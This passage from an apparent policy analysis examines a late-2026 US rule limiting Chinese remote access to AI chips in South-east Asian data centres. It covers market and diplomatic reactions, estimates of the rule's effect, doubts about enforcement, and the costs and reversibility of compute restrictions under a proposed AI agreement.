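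A delay in computing power does not necessarily delay AI by the same amount. ServerNews reports that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. IFP gives distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, as one reason. A developer that loses chips but can still use distillation may fall behind by less than the hardware figures imply.

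An evaluation should also report the compute denied to large training customers separately from the compute denied to everyone else, because the total doesn't show who lost access. Suppose large AI laboratories had used 70 of the 100 units, and hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses the other 30. The laboratories have money and lawyers, so they replace 55 units, while the others replace only 10. The total denied is still 35 units, but 20 of those would have gone to users whom the parties had little reason to restrict.

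### The first weeks of the US rule

Investors reacted within a day of the announcement. On 17 November 2026, shares in the Malaysian companies MN Holdings and Critical Holdings each fell by nearly 20 per cent, and those in YTL Power, an Nvidia partner, fell by almost 10 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. Natixis reported that lenders were becoming more cautious, citing a frozen $480 million loan for Nvidia hardware.

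Natixis estimates that 32 per cent of the data-centre capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 per cent. Natixis puts the share above 45 per cent in Malaysia and Thailand and at around 15 per cent in Singapore. These figures cover all data-centre capacity, not just advanced chips, so they are a better guide to the business at risk than to the AI training the rule might stop.

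The governments concerned have tried to keep both American and Chinese customers. The Straits Times' *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* attributes part of South-east Asia's appeal to its willingness to do business with both Washington and Beijing. Singapore opened talks with US officials about how the rule would work and sought arrangements to let legitimate companies keep access to advanced technology. Malaysia also has much at stake, having recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of data-centre investment since 2021. Chinese companies have not left the region, and Alibaba Cloud opened its sixth data centre in Malaysia on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, according to iG.

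China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it went against understandings between the two governments. He promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies but did not name any, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Trump and Xi still held their talks in Shenzhen that week. Chinese experts told the newspaper that the rule would disrupt supply chains without stopping China's progress in AI. The Chinese state owns Global Times, so the paper is likely to print that view, but the IFP figures suggest the view may be partly right.

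American analysts expect more from the rule. ChinaTalk estimates that restricting remote access could extend the United States' lead by about six months. It argues that rented chips matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. It estimates that they make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could only have rented these chips or bought them from smugglers.

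ChinaTalk's estimate depends on the Commerce Department enforcing the rule, but ChinaTalk doubts that it will. The department expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year, so its staff could probably examine each one closely if they wanted to. Ryan Fedasiuk, a think-tank researcher interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, also thinks the rule's success depends entirely on enforcement. He adds that, according to the White House, Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. A delay to Moonshot's next model would be weak evidence that the rule works, since AI developers miss deadlines for many reasons. Occupancy figures from before the February 2027 licence deadline will also be little help in judging the rule's effect.

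### Lost business and restored access

Cloud companies in the parties bear the most visible cost. They lose customers, some of whom will not return, and they pay for ownership checks and legal advice on those they keep. Smaller operators suffer more, because one large tenant may account for most of their income and they cannot quickly replace it. Civilian users in non-parties lose services or pay more for them. Customers in the parties may pay slightly less for a while as capacity opens up, but that benefit disappears if operators then cancel new data centres.

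In return, the parties get a measure they can reverse quickly. A provider with free chips can reopen an account the same day, and the customer's software will run as before. Governments can also act quickly. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its Affiliates Rule with a single notice, about six weeks after issuing it. The parties to an AI agreement could therefore cut off a state that hid a large training run and restore its access once inspectors were satisfied.

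Reopening access does not always bring customers back, however. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would deny licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and began to consider them. But Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of the year, and that both US controls and Beijing's own orders were pushing American chips out of the market. A government that has paid for its own chip industry during a ban has a reason to protect it afterwards.

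The promise of access is also less attractive to states considering joining because access can be cut off quickly. A government that has watched others lose service at 90 days' notice may prefer to build its own data centres, even at a higher price. The agreement could reduce that fear by guaranteeing access within, say, 30 days of ratification and allowing the parties to withdraw it only after an independent finding of a breach.
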